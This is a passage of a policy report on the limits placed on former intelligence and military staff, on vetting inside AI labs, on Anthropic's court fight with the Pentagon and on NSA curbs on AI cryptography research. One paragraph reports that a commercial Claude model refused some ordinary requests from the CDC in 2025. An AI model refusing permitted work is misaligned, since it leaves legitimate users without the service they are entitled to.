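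Mulligan then defended the agreement in public. Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) reports that she told the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown that it excluded covert and intelligence work under Title 50, the part of American law that covers most of what the CIA and NSA do. She also wrote that she would want to work with the NSA "if the right safeguards were in place", and that she had no obligation to share the contract's text. Her refusal may reflect habits from a career in secret work, but companies routinely keep contracts confidential. One of her assurances was that the Pentagon had no legal authority to analyse commercially available data at scale. The Intercept found this false, and a declassified intelligence report describes the Pentagon doing such analysis.

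Other former officials took Anthropic's side. Former CIA director Michael Hayden signed a letter calling the label a misuse of a power meant for foreign adversaries (Gizmodo, *Former Military Officials, Academics, and Tech Policy Leaders Denounce Pentagon's Tactics*). Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, also criticised the Pentagon, but he co-founded a political fund that Anthropic partly finances. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a court brief supporting the company. More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, also filed a supporting brief (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). OpenAI told the government that it opposed the label.

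Meanwhile Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon and wrote the memo justifying the label, had come from Uber, so a person's career was a poor guide to which side they took. Anthropic kept its two limits even though its council of former defence and intelligence leaders was already in place, which is evidence against the idea that veterans reliably loosen a company's rules.

### The courts disagree

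Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws. On 27 August the California court ruled mostly for the company, finding that officials had unlawfully punished it for criticising them. Michael's memo of 2 March had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation, but the government had since backed away from that claim. Two days after writing the memo, Michael had emailed Amodei about a possible contract, saying "I think we are very close here."

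The federal appeals court in Washington, however, upheld the other label on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude not to perform national-security work (Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude and excluding it from defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks it probably will, because it has reversed three major pro-government rulings since 2018.

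The judges' different answers depend partly on how a company can build a norm into a product. Anthropic can't change a model that the Pentagon is already running, as the California court stressed, but it does train the next one. In 2025 an ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from America's public-health agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix this. Nobody suggested that the refusals were malicious, but they show that a norm can be trained into a model and reach every customer without any employee changing jobs. Katsas's fear is reasonable to that extent, although the Pentagon tests each new model before using it and can reject one that refuses too much.

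The label also changed what other companies stand to lose by refusing. Anthropic presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. This pressure came too late to explain what OpenAI did in 2024 or Google did in 2025, but it may well make companies hesitate to bring such limits back.

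### What AI researchers think of military work

Survey evidence suggests that many AI researchers draw the line in roughly the same place as Anthropic. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by Baobao Zhang, Markus Anderljung and colleagues, reports an autumn 2019 survey of 524 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Respondents overwhelmingly opposed research on lethal autonomous weapons but objected much less to other military uses, particularly logistics. Only about one in six of those invited took part, so people with strong opinions may be over-represented.

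Catherine Aiken, Rebecca Kagan and Michael Page of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology surveyed 160 American AI professionals for a report published in November 2020. Only about a quarter felt negative about working on AI projects funded by the Pentagon. Respondents were more willing to work on humanitarian projects than on battlefield ones. Fewer than one in ten Google employees signed the Maven petition, though it is probably the reason some people think the whole profession is hostile to the military.

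Both surveys predate the war in Ukraine, ChatGPT and the labs' classified work, and neither tracked the same people over time. They also didn't record whether respondents had worked with a former intelligence officer, which researchers would need to know to study how norms move with people.

No published study has compared AI companies before and after they hired security veterans. The Midas Project has dated changes in company policy and the Revolving Door Project has named many of the recruits, so a researcher could check whether policies loosened faster at companies after such hires than at similar companies without them. But there are only a handful of frontier labs, nearly all of them have hired former officials, and the same government has been pressing them all. If the labs allowed it, repeated anonymous surveys of teams that do and don't gain a veteran would be more informative, because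 colleagues within one company face the same commercial and political pressure.

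## What may former intelligence and military staff do next?

An engineer who leaves an American spy agency can take almost any job in the United States. The main limits are on work for foreign governments. From 2014 the law required some former intelligence staff to report security work for foreign governments. In March 2022, six months after the Project Raven settlement, Congress barred them from such work for 30 months after leaving. That December it made the ban permanent for six countries.

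### The American bans

The rules in section 3073a of the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* apply only to people who have held a "covered intelligence position". The head of each agency decides which posts qualify, based on the holder's level of access to sensitive sources and methods or other exceptionally sensitive matters. Contractors count as employees, as do service members assigned to an agency.

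The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Requirements for Certain Employment Activities by Former Intelligence Community Employees* (Directive 712) directs agency heads to consider whether a job needs a Top Secret clearance, whether it gives access to especially restricted programmes, and whether that access is continuous or limited to a single briefing. These factors measure access to secrets rather than skill. Most people who write exploits for an agency probably have plenty of both, but the same rules apply to an administrator who can read everything but cannot program.

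The statute covers employment by a foreign government, representing one, or giving it advice or services, if the work relates to national security, intelligence, the military or internal security. It also covers such work for any company that a foreign government directly or indirectly supervises, directs, controls, finances or subsidises, "in whole or in major part".

Someone who has held a covered post may never take a job of this kind for China, Russia, North Korea, Iran, Cuba or Syria. For every other country, including close allies such as Britain, she must wait 30 months. The 30 months start when she leaves the covered post, even if she stays at the agency. If she spends her last two and a half years there in a role without sensitive access, she can resign and start work for one of these other governments the next day.

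She must still report the job when she accepts it, and again every year. This duty has no end date, so it can apply to a job she takes twenty years later. A deliberate breach of either ban or of the reporting duty carries up to five years in prison.

A former employee's old agency can waive either the 30-month ban or the permanent ban for up to five years at a time. Under Directive 712, the Director of National Intelligence made that decision, and could waive the 30-month ban only if doing so would advance American security and the permanent ban only if refusing would gravely damage intelligence operations. In December 2024, Congress gave the decision to the head of each agency, who has to find only that a waiver will not harm national security. The Department of Energy's *Reporting Requirements for Former DOE-IN Employees* already applies the new test to the department's intelligence office.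 The agency knows the applicant's work better than the Director does, but its managers may be friends with the applicant. Congress gets a quarterly notice of each waiver, which lists the applicant's former post and new employer.

A waiver also pauses the 30-month waiting period. Suppose the law had existed in 2013, and an analyst left a covered post that January to work for CyberPoint in the Emirates under a three-year waiver. An agency would probably have granted the waiver, because the State Department had approved CyberPoint's contract. Without the pause, her 30 months would have run out in mid-2015, and she could have followed her managers to DarkMatter in 2016. With the pause, she would still have had the full 30 months to wait when the waiver ended.

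The bans don't apply to people who left covered posts before Congress passed them. Current staff could avoid the permanent ban by leaving a covered post within 30 to 60 days of receiving notice. These exemptions are fair to people who took the job under older rules, but they let many people who served while the spyware market was growing take jobs that their successors can't.

Most former soldiers have never held a covered intelligence post, but a separate law restricts their work too. Section 989 of Title 10, *Prohibition on Former Members of the Armed Forces Accepting Post-service Employment*, permanently bars all former service members from security work for "countries of concern", which include China. The defence secretary can add any country that acts as a proxy for one of these.

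Under Section 989, the Pentagon can withhold a violator's pay and benefits and revoke any clearance, but the section sets no prison term. These penalties would deter a retired colonel with a pension much more than a 26-year-old programmer who served one term and left. Other criminal laws still apply to both.

### Four engineers

Suppose four engineers leave covered posts at the same American agency on 1 January 2027. Their 30 months would end on 1 July 2029.

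Anna joins an American AI lab. The lab is a private domestic company, so she needs no waiver and has nothing to report, even if her job is teaching a model to find flaws in phones. Gulf state funds have invested in several American labs, but a small stake would hardly mean that a government finances a lab "in major part", a phrase the statute doesn't define.

It is less clear whether the ban applies if the lab sends Anna to help an allied defence ministry use its models. She would then be providing a security service to a foreign government through the lab. The definition covers "any provision of advice or services" and does not exempt people whose American employer signs the contract. But the ban itself applies to holding a "position of employment" of the kind defined, and Anna's position is at the lab. A careful lawyer would tell her to ask before taking the assignment.

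Suppose Ben wants to do defence work for an AI company that a Gulf state owns. The job meets the definition on both ownership and subject, so he needs a waiver until July 2029. After that he can start without one, but must report the job every year. If the company instead hires him in 2027 to schedule hospital appointments, neither ban applies. Colleagues in the defence division could still ask him for advice over lunch, and answering might count as a service to the company, but probably nobody would find out.

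Many people with useful skills fall outside these rules. The Defense Digital Service, whose staff an Emirati general tried to hire in 2025, was a Pentagon technology team, not an intelligence agency, so section 3073a would not have covered its engineers unless they had earlier held a covered post elsewhere. Section 989 would have covered the veterans among them only if the defence secretary had declared the Emirates a proxy for a country of concern. Most of the team could therefore have accepted jobs with the Emiratis without breaking either law.

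Clara joins a private European spyware vendor that sells only to governments. No government owns the vendor or appoints its directors. A company's customers don't usually count as its financiers, though one could say that interior ministries finance the vendor if they provide all of its income. Even then, the vendor may have ten government customers, none of which provides the major part of its income.

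Her duties matter too. If she helps a police force keep the spyware running, she is providing the force with a service. If she finds flaws that her employer builds into a product for a reseller, her work reaches a government only through those two companies. The definition mentions "direct or indirect employment", but it is unclear whether "indirect" also applies to services. The law punishes only knowing and wilful breaches, so this uncertainty would help Clara in court, much as the history of Project Raven helped its managers. The law is much clearer about Ben, even though a vendor with many customers can spread Clara's skills further than his employer could spread his.

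David designs delivery routes for a Chinese company that the state finances. China is on the permanent list and the company fits the definition, but the work has nothing to do with security. Under the current wording, he may do this work without reporting it.

Congress made that clear only in December 2024, when it moved the phrase about national security to the end and made it apply to all three kinds of work. Before that, the phrase came straight after "advice or services", so a reader could think that it limited only those and that the law banned every kind of employment. Section 989 still has the older word order. If David is also an Army veteran, then under a strict reading he could lose his military benefits for taking a job that the stricter-looking intelligence law allows.

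Since 2024, all four have been able to ask their old agency for a written opinion on whether a job falls within the definition. The agency may decline to give one.

### What is left after 30 months

How much a waiting period protects depends on how quickly the engineer's knowledge loses value. If the value halves at a steady rate, the share left is one half raised to the power of (wait ÷ halving time). After 30 months, knowledge that halves in value every nine months keeps about 10% of its value, and knowledge that halves every five years keeps about 71%. These rates are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones. The other waits in the table are those Australia uses.

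| Wait | Value halves every 9 months | Value halves every 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 40% | 87% |
| 30 months | 10% | 71% |
| 5 years | 1% | 50% |
| 10 years | 0.01% | 25% |

Exploits probably go out of date quickly, since a software update can weaken them at any time, as DarkMatter found. An old exploit can still be useful to criminals, though, as the Coruna toolkit was. Passwords, maps of target networks and unpublished tricks for training the latest models also go out of date quickly.

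Judgement about where a flaw is likely to be, or how to run a team of hackers, is closer to the second column. It may lose no value during the wait, because Clara could spend those 30 months finding flaws for an American security company and arrive in Europe better at it than when she left the agency. A ban of this length is therefore less effective at containing tacit knowledge, which leavers can't help taking with them, than at protecting facts they shouldn't disclose anyway.

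The delay still has some value, because a government that has to wait until 2029 for Ben's help gets its capability later, and may give up or hire someone less able. The delay also makes it harder to hire a whole team. DarkMatter's recruits moved together, but ten colleagues who leave covered posts at different times become free at different times, and some will have settled elsewhere by then.

### Australia's permits

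Australia's equivalent is the *Defence Amendment (Safeguarding Australia’s Military Secrets) Act 2024*. It applies to former members of the permanent forces, reservists who served full-time, and former civilian staff of the defence department and the submarine agency. They need a permit to do any work for a foreign military or government body, even if it doesn't concern security, with exceptions such as humanitarian aid. The maximum penalty is 20 years in prison, four times the American maximum.

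A company also counts as a government body if it meets two conditions. The foreign state must hold more than half of its shares, votes or board seats, or control it in some other way, and the company must have special legal rights or privileges because of that tie. If David were a former Australian officer and his Chinese employer met both conditions, he would need a permit even to plan its delivery routes.

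Clara's case would be easier for Australian officials than for American ones if Peter West, the defence department's security chief, is right about the law. In Military Shop's *New law former defence personnel need approval for overseas work*, West gives the example of an Australian who works for Boeing while Boeing trains pilots for India. He said the Australian needs a permit "because India is the end beneficiary, not Boeing". A court might take a narrower view, because the Act applies to work "for, or on behalf of" a government body.

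Anna and anyone who works for an allied state would have less trouble. The Australian Department of Defence's *Safeguarding Australia’s Military Secrets (SAMS) Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) lists the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand among the exempt countries. But American law requires a former NSA engineer to wait 30 months, or get a waiver, before doing security work for any country on Australia's exempt list other than the United States.

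In Australia, too, the wait before former staff no longer need a permit depends on their role, and is one, five or ten years, according to the Minister for Defence's *Explanatory Statement, Defence (Non-foreign work restricted individual) Amendment Determination 2024* (2024). Legal officers wait five years and air traffic controllers wait one. The amendment, made in August 2024, raised the wait for geospatial intelligence staff from five years to ten, in line with similar intelligence work. It also corrected an error that had given members of a military band a ten-year wait.

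Setting different periods for different jobs is more sensible than a single period for everyone, because a band member and an intelligence analyst know very different things. But the categories follow job titles, and two analysts with the same title may differ as much as the members of a ten-person hacking team. The Australian Department of Defence's *SAMS consultation paper* seeks views on further changes to the list.

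Permits last up to three years and cost nothing. The minister must refuse one if he reasonably believes the work would harm Australia's security, defence or international relations. An applicant can ask for a review of a refusal, whereas Directive 712 allows no appeal if an American waiver is refused.

The Act's list of former defence staff omits the Australian Signals Directorate, where offensive hackers are most likely to work and which employed Peter Williams. Former directorate staff still face some limits, because a separate offence covers any Australian who trains a foreign military or government body in military tactics or the use of controlled military goods. The parliamentary committee that examined the bill asked for a review of whether the rules on former intelligence officers' foreign work should be stronger (PJCIS, 2024). Adding the directorate to the list would not have stopped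 Williams from joining Trenchant, whose owner is American.

### Britain, Israel and China

Britain relies more on secrecy law than on banning jobs. The Official Secrets Act 1989 forbids former intelligence staff to disclose what they learned at work, however long ago they left. The National Security Act 2023 makes it a crime, punishable by up to 14 years in prison, to help a foreign intelligence service with activities in Britain or against British interests. These laws can be used against a former officer who reveals an agency's methods, but they are less suited to one who works for a customer with no interest in Britain and uses only her general skill at finding flaws.

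For up to two years after they leave, British civil servants and military officers must also ask permission before taking some jobs. The government wrote those rules mainly to stop officials from doing favours for future employers, and breaking them is not in itself a crime.

Israel's 1969 law on people who leave public service has a similar purpose. It limits their dealings with their old department and with companies they made decisions about, usually for a year. A 21-year-old leaving Unit 8200 has made no such decisions, so the law hardly affects her. Israel uses export licences to try to control what its veterans do for foreign customers, and it reportedly granted such licences for the team that went to Singapore.

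China has reportedly restricted travel by people who never worked for the state. In February 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. The next month, The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. Both are press accounts, and it is unclear how many people the restrictions affect.

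A travel limit can block ways of spreading knowledge that a job ban leaves open. The laser builders in Collins's study, for example, learned mostly without changing jobs. A researcher who can't attend a conference abroad can't reveal a training method in conversation there, but she can't learn one either, and a country that keeps its best researchers at home may miss out on more ideas than it protects. A travel limit also restricts her freedom far more than a 30-month wait for one type of job.

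### The Pall Mall promises

Point 10.b of the Pall Mall Process code is the closest thing to an international rule on staff who leave government. The states that support it say they will develop measures to minimise the risk that officials use offensive cyber skills irresponsibly after government service. The code suggests that governments could put controls on contracted researchers, and could offer skilled people incentives to behave well alongside measures to deter misuse.

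The suggestion about contractors is useful because companies such as Trenchant do much of this work. But to follow the code, governments need only "explore opportunities" for either measure. The code sets no waiting period and names no forbidden employers. Section 3073a already places stricter limits on American staff than point 10.b requires.

Some security researchers worry that governments will over-regulate. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Next phase of Pall Mall Process begins on governance of hacking tools* warns that the Pall Mall code's reference to controls on researchers could lead to restrictive licensing. Because defenders and attackers need the same skills, badly written licensing rules could stop repairs as well as attacks. Under the code, however, measures to deter misuse should not restrict legitimate security work.

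The guidelines for companies that followed in November 2026 have less support than the code for states. Martin (2026), in *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms*, reports that 14 of the 43 governments at the conference endorsed them, while 27 have signed the code. Under the guidelines, companies should vet their customers, build in technical safeguards, and stop sales and support when there is a credible risk of serious misuse. These measures cover what a vendor sells and to whom, but not whom it hires. They could still limit how Clara's skills are used if her employer follows them.

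There are no penalties for companies that don't. Pressure would have to come from the governments that buy the tools and license their export. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, an American think tank, told Starks that countries are acting on their own and there is no clear way to track what they do. A government could therefore support point 10.b for years without anyone being able to tell whether it had done anything about its own former staff.

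### Who gets caught

Australian police brought the first charge under the 2024 law in April 2026, almost two years after it came into force. According to the Australian Federal Police's *SA Army reservist charged with breaching Defence legislation* (2026), a 25-year-old army reservist had served Ukraine as a drone operator from May 2025 without a permit. He returned home in January, and police say they found images on his devices that linked him to the war. AAP's *Reservist charged with fighting in Ukraine granted bail* reported that a court granted him bail.

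If the allegation is true, he broke the law, because Ukraine isn't an exempt country. But Australia has sent Ukraine weapons to fight the same war, and a young reservist would probably learn more from eight months of flying drones there than he could teach the Ukrainians. The case shows that the police will enforce the law against someone who comes home with evidence on his phone, but it gives little evidence of whether they could find an engineer who quietly advises a foreign ministry from Dubai.

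In the United States, no prosecution under section 3073a is widely known. The law is young, and someone who left a covered post in April 2022 had finished the 30-month wait by October 2024. *Thinking about working overseas?*, a notice from Australia's Department of Veterans' Affairs, says the United States recently charged former military personnel with training foreign forces, but under export-control law. Prosecutors already know how to use that law, and it also applies to people who never held a covered post.

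Detection is harder, because an agency learns about a former employee's foreign job mainly when she reports it, and someone willing to break the ban is unlikely to report herself. The Director of National Intelligence must tell Congress every year how many former staff hold such jobs, and for which employers and governments, and must certify that agencies have adequate systems for collecting the reports. Those numbers would help outsiders judge how large the flow is, but they would still omit Clara if she decided that her job didn't count, and David, who has nothing to report.

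### Would bans drive people away?

Bans can make it harder for agencies to recruit and to fill sensitive posts. A young programmer choosing between the NSA and a technology company may not want a permanent restriction and a lifelong duty to report. Current staff may refuse posts covered by the ban, which could leave the most sensitive work to less able people. The American ban probably deters few recruits, because it leaves the whole domestic private sector open and most American engineers never plan to work for a foreign government. The same ban would hurt recruitment much more in a small country with few technology companies.

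Employers can also recruit from other countries. DarkMatter hired from around the world, and a Gulf company that can't hire an American this year may find an Israeli or a European. The Pall Mall code recognises that companies also move to escape strict rules, and encourages states to share good practice so that there are fewer differences to exploit. Recorded Future, a security company, predicts in *From Pegasus to Pall Mall* that the market will split, with some vendors serving states that signed the code and others serving buyers likely to abuse the tools. If that happens, bans in the signatory states will keep some skilled people out of the second market, and vendors there will pay more for the people they can still hire.

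Governments could prevent some of these moves by paying departing staff not to join risky foreign employers. Suppose an agency pays each departing engineer $150,000 a year for the 30 months, or $375,000 in total. If 100 engineers leave and only two would have joined such an employer, the agency spends $37.5 million to prevent two moves, or almost $19 million each. If it can limit the offer to ten people, including those two, the cost falls to less than $2 million per move, roughly what DarkMatter paid for two phone exploits in 2016. Apart from DarkMatter's, these figures are invented, but they suggest that such payments make sense only when an agency has a good idea of who is likely to join a risky foreign employer.

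Money wouldn't stop everyone, since Williams was already very well paid when he sold Trenchant's exploits. Money would probably have more effect on people like the former Defense Digital Service staff, who had just left secure jobs when recruiters approached them.

Advice is much less burdensome, and some of Project Raven's recruits might have stayed at home if they had talked frankly with their old agency. Congress has since provided for written opinions, and in December 2025 it ordered briefings for departing service members on how foreign governments recruit people like them. West said in *Safeguarding Australia's Military Secrets legislation* (2024) that his department was holding weekly briefings for industry. Advice can help only if the officials giving it recognise the risk, and the Pentagon office that the Emirati general approached apparently did not.

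## Can clearances and vetting work inside AI firms?

The bans on foreign work apply once someone has left an agency. A security clearance takes effect much earlier, because it determines which secrets a person may learn, and the promise to keep those secrets has no end date. AI companies have begun to copy parts of this system for their own staff. In December 2026 the NSA was considering whether some of those staff should need a government clearance.

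### What a clearance involves

An American can apply for a security clearance only if a government agency, or a company that does classified work, sponsors her for a job that requires one. The company also needs a facility clearance, for which officials examine who owns it and how it stores secrets.

She then fills in the SF-86, a form that covers her past addresses and jobs, her relatives and contacts abroad, her debts and any drug use. Investigators compare her answers with official records and talk to people who know her. They may also look at mental-health treatment and social media, and some agencies require a polygraph test. Lying on the form can be a crime. A commercial check typically covers only criminal records and past employment, as Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Security Priorities*.

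Officials judge the results of an applicant's background investigation as a whole, and a central concern is whether a foreign intelligence service could bribe or blackmail her. If she is cleared, automated checks of criminal, financial and other records run for as long as she holds the clearance. Under the older system, investigators reviewed clearance holders only every five or ten years.

Even a Top Secret clearance doesn't entitle its holder to read every secret at that level. She must also have a "need to know", meaning her work requires the particular information. For example, a programmer who breaks into Russian phones isn't allowed to read about Chinese submarines, because she doesn't need that information for her job.

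Secrecy agreements still bind intelligence staff after they leave, and many must also submit books, articles and talks for official review before publishing them. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. When the US government sued him, it conceded for the purposes of the case that the book revealed no secrets, but in 1980 the Supreme Court still allowed the government to take his earnings from the book.

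### Most of what a lab knows is not classified

These duties apply to classified information. Under Executive Order 13526, signed in 2009, the government can classify only information that it owns, controls, produced or had someone else produce. A training method that a lab's researchers invent with the lab's own money meets none of these conditions.

A researcher can hold a Top Secret clearance for her company's Pentagon work and describe the company's unclassified methods to a rival without breaking her secrecy agreement with the government. Her employer could sue her, and officials might count it against her when they next reviewed her clearance. The main exception is nuclear weapons. American law treats information about their design as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, but no such law exists for AI.

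Like Britain's secrecy laws, a clearance does little to stop a former agency engineer from using her general skills for a private employer. The need-to-know rule limits what she can take with her, since someone who has seen only one part of a programme can't describe the rest. The rule also makes the programme less efficient, as Ouagrham-Gormley found in biological weapons work.

### Impostors and pressure

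The NSA announced on 8 December 2026 that it was working with AI companies to counter foreign spies (DiMolfetta, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, 2026). The agency said the spies were "actively targeting" the companies' people as well as their technology (The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, 2026).

Before its stock-market listing, Anthropic warned investors about impostors and about pressure on existing staff. Companies tend to list remote risks in such warnings, partly so that investors can't later sue over an omission. The warning about impostors is stronger evidence because, Constantin reported, Anthropic wrote that they had already targeted it and that it expected more.

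The best-documented impostors come from North Korea. In July 2024 KnowBe4, an American company that trains office workers to spot hackers, said it had hired one as a software engineer. He had used a stolen American identity and a photograph altered with AI to pass a background check and four video interviews. The company caught him when his new laptop started loading malware, and said it had lost no data.

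Such workers often need an accomplice in the United States. Christina Chapman kept employers' laptops running at her home in Arizona so that North Koreans abroad appeared to be working from there. According to the Justice Department, the scheme placed workers at 309 American companies and earned more than $17 million. A judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison in July 2025.

These workers mostly wanted to earn money for their government, which threatens a lab less than the theft of a model would. But in another case, prosecutors said someone abroad had opened export-controlled files at a Californian defence contractor that develops AI equipment. Nextgov reported in December 2026 that Amazon had flagged nearly 3,900 attempts by suspected North Korean operatives to get jobs. One operative can apply many times, so the number of people was probably much smaller.

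A company can stop most impostors without a government clearance system by meeting each recruit in person, checking original documents, and refusing to send a laptop to an address it hasn't checked. An employee whom a foreign service threatens or bribes after she is hired is much harder to identify, because everything she told the company when it hired her was true.

### What the labs do now

The labs' best-known precautions are physical. OpenAI closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", and keeps private meeting rooms in a separate area with its own access rules. Meta's Superintelligence Lab occupies a building that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Constantin takes these details from the Financial Times. Anthropic told the newspaper that it has strict vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risks.

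A company can apply the need-to-know rule by using separate offices. This limits what people overhear, but not what people inside the closed area already know. The companies have also published too little about their vetting for outsiders to judge it.

In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) propose that labs tell regulators how they vet staff, how many people have each level of access and how many security violations they record. The labs would submit this in a confidential annex, because a public account of their defences would help a dishonest employee get past them. California and New York already require large developers to report on the risks of using their models internally, but let the companies decide most of what the reports contain.

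An insider at a lab can also do damage without stealing anything. Delaney and colleagues point out that staff may have access to models more capable than any the public can use, sometimes without the usual safety filters. A lab that carefully vets only the people who can copy its weights would therefore miss others who could misuse the models.

### Five levels of trust

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft published in March, contains the most detailed plan for private vetting. SL5, or Security Level 5, is protection that could plausibly thwart the most capable states. The non-profit task force behind the draft consulted security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, and wants labs to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029.

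Under the draft, every job at a lab gets one of five sensitivity levels, depending on its access to the most important models and to critical infrastructure. Everyone fills in a private version of the SF-86, and the requirements then rise with the level.

| Level | Vetting | Monitoring | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic checks, repeated every 18 months | Periodic criminal checks and account audits | Non-disclosure agreement; acknowledgement of monitoring |
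| 2 | Deeper and more frequent than level 1 | As level 1 | As level 1 |
| 3 | Deeper and more frequent again | Closer | Also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Adds interviews with the employee and referees | Closer again | Also give notice of travel and accept that some actions need two people |
| 5 | As level 4, repeated every 13 months | Intensive monitoring of work on the most restricted systems | Also follow special rules for handling weights and accept post-employment restrictions |

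Only people at level 5 may enter the most secure areas without an escort, and at least two of them must be there at all times. Two people must approve any operation on the protected weights, and at least one of them must be at level 5.

The post-employment restrictions apply only to level 5, the people who look after the weights. This makes sense for preventing theft, but less for protecting tacit knowledge. A researcher who knows why the last training run succeeded may be worth more to a rival than a former custodian who no longer has access to the weights. The draft counts research that would help an adversary build a comparable model as an asset to protect, so a lab could put such a researcher at level 5. But if it put all its leading researchers there, it would be asking the people its competitors most want to hire to accept intensive monitoring and limits on future jobs.

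Thiergart and colleagues call their scheme the strongest feasible private version of a government clearance, but leave open whether it is strong enough. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. With the full $1 billion, the attacker could offer one custodian $10 million and spend only 1% of its budget. Peter Williams, the intelligence veteran who ran the exploit firm Trenchant, collected less than a seventh of that from his Russian buyer.

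A private employer can ask the same questions as the government, but it can't search intelligence files for an applicant's foreign contacts. An applicant who hides a relationship with a foreign official from the government also risks prosecution, but if she hides it from a private employer, the employer can usually do little more than dismiss her.

Government vetting sometimes fails too. Aldrich Ames passed two CIA polygraph tests while he was selling secrets to Moscow. Williams had worked for an intelligence agency that vets its staff thoroughly, but he began stealing years after he left it, and checks on a person's past can miss what they decide to do later.

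Requiring two people to approve each request is a better defence against bribery than vetting, and it doesn't require the lab to know whom it can trust. Suppose one custodian in 100 would accept a bribe. If the lab picks pairs at random, the chance that both custodians would accept is one in 10,000. The protection is weaker if custodians can choose their partners, or if the second person approves requests without reading them.

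### How the government could help

Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 specialists from industry, government and civil society to help set priorities for AI security. Better background checks ranked tenth for cost-effectiveness, a measure that also reflected how hard each idea would be to carry out and how much others were already doing about it. Background checks did not make the top ten for importance.

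The government could sponsor lab researchers in sensitive jobs for full security clearances. It would then vet them as it vets defence contractors, and could show them secret intelligence about who was trying to recruit them. Labs would need facility clearances and trained security officers, and Gekker and colleagues recommend helping them with both. OpenAI already has cleared engineers for its Pentagon work, but they hold clearances because they use classified networks, not because they have access to the company's model weights.

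Alternatively, officials could run only selected checks, such as whether an applicant has links to a foreign intelligence service, without issuing a clearance. This seems better for most lab staff, because it gives the company information it can't get for itself and leaves the rest of the hiring decision to the company. It would need safeguards, such as a legal right to appeal, because an applicant who lost a job over a secret file would otherwise struggle to correct a mistake in it.

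The agenda also includes a cheaper measure, in which the NSA's AI Security Center could give labs unclassified accounts of how foreign intelligence services approach lab employees. An employee who recognises a fake consultancy's first friendly message as a recruitment attempt may report it before anyone has leverage over her.

### The NSA and cryptography

Clearances for lab researchers became a practical question in late 2026. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that AI companies had told the NSA they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work.

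Reuters reported on 6 December that the NSA was considering restrictions on AI-powered cryptography research. Geo News published the story the next day as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). People doing sensitive cryptography work at AI companies might need a government clearance. The NSA might also require a first look at any significant code-breaking result and limits on customers' use of AI to find weaknesses in encryption.

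The Reuters report relies on two anonymous sources. They said the NSA had shared its proposals with the companies, but Reuters could not establish whether these would become formal rules, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply. The sources also said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the NSA's request. VandeHei was less certain that all of them had. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) cites earlier reports of pauses by The Information and The New York Times, so there is better evidence for the pauses than for the proposed rules.

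The NSA responded on 8 December that it was "not slowing down advances in technology". DiMolfetta reported that the agency did not say whether it had asked for a pause.

It is unclear how the NSA could impose clearances on work that the companies own. The NSA could pay for the research under a classified contract, so that the government owned the results, or rely on the companies to agree to clearances. Otherwise it would probably need a new law. According to Reuters, the government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science, and its attempt in the 1990s to control the use and export of strong encryption failed.

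The industry's main objection concerns China. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. The comparison exaggerates the loss, because the 90-day gap is between models in general and the pause affected one field of research. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, argued more broadly to Reuters that foreign companies will do the research Americans can't, and that nobody can "maintain a monopoly over math".

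He is right in the long run, but a delay can still be useful. In 1973 a mathematician at GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, devised the encryption method now known as RSA. The agency kept it secret, and three researchers in America invented it independently four years later. IBM's researchers kept a secret for much longer. In 1974 they knew of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers, and after talking to the NSA they did not publish it. Outside researchers described it only around 1990.

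The IBM case is the closer parallel, since company staff kept a code-breaking method secret at an intelligence agency's request. But few people outside governments studied ciphers in 1974. Today many companies have models that can search for such methods, so a similar secret would probably last months or a few years.

A first look would also let the NSA choose between helping to fix a flaw and keeping it for its own spying, since the agency breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American networks. Not everyone would trust it with that choice. Its conduct in December was more reassuring. VandeHei reports that the labs' findings led it to warn the public sooner than the companies had expected. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the government was right to decide who sees such work, though his company depends on the government's goodwill.

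### Time, openness and nationality

Full clearances are slow. In early 2025, new Top Secret cases took about eight months on average, excluding the slowest tenth. The SL5 task force wants labs to be able to switch to its highest level of security within six months of deciding to. A lab that relied on new government clearances would have to start the paperwork before it made that decision. Temporary access can shorten the wait, but it lets people see secrets before their vetting is finished.

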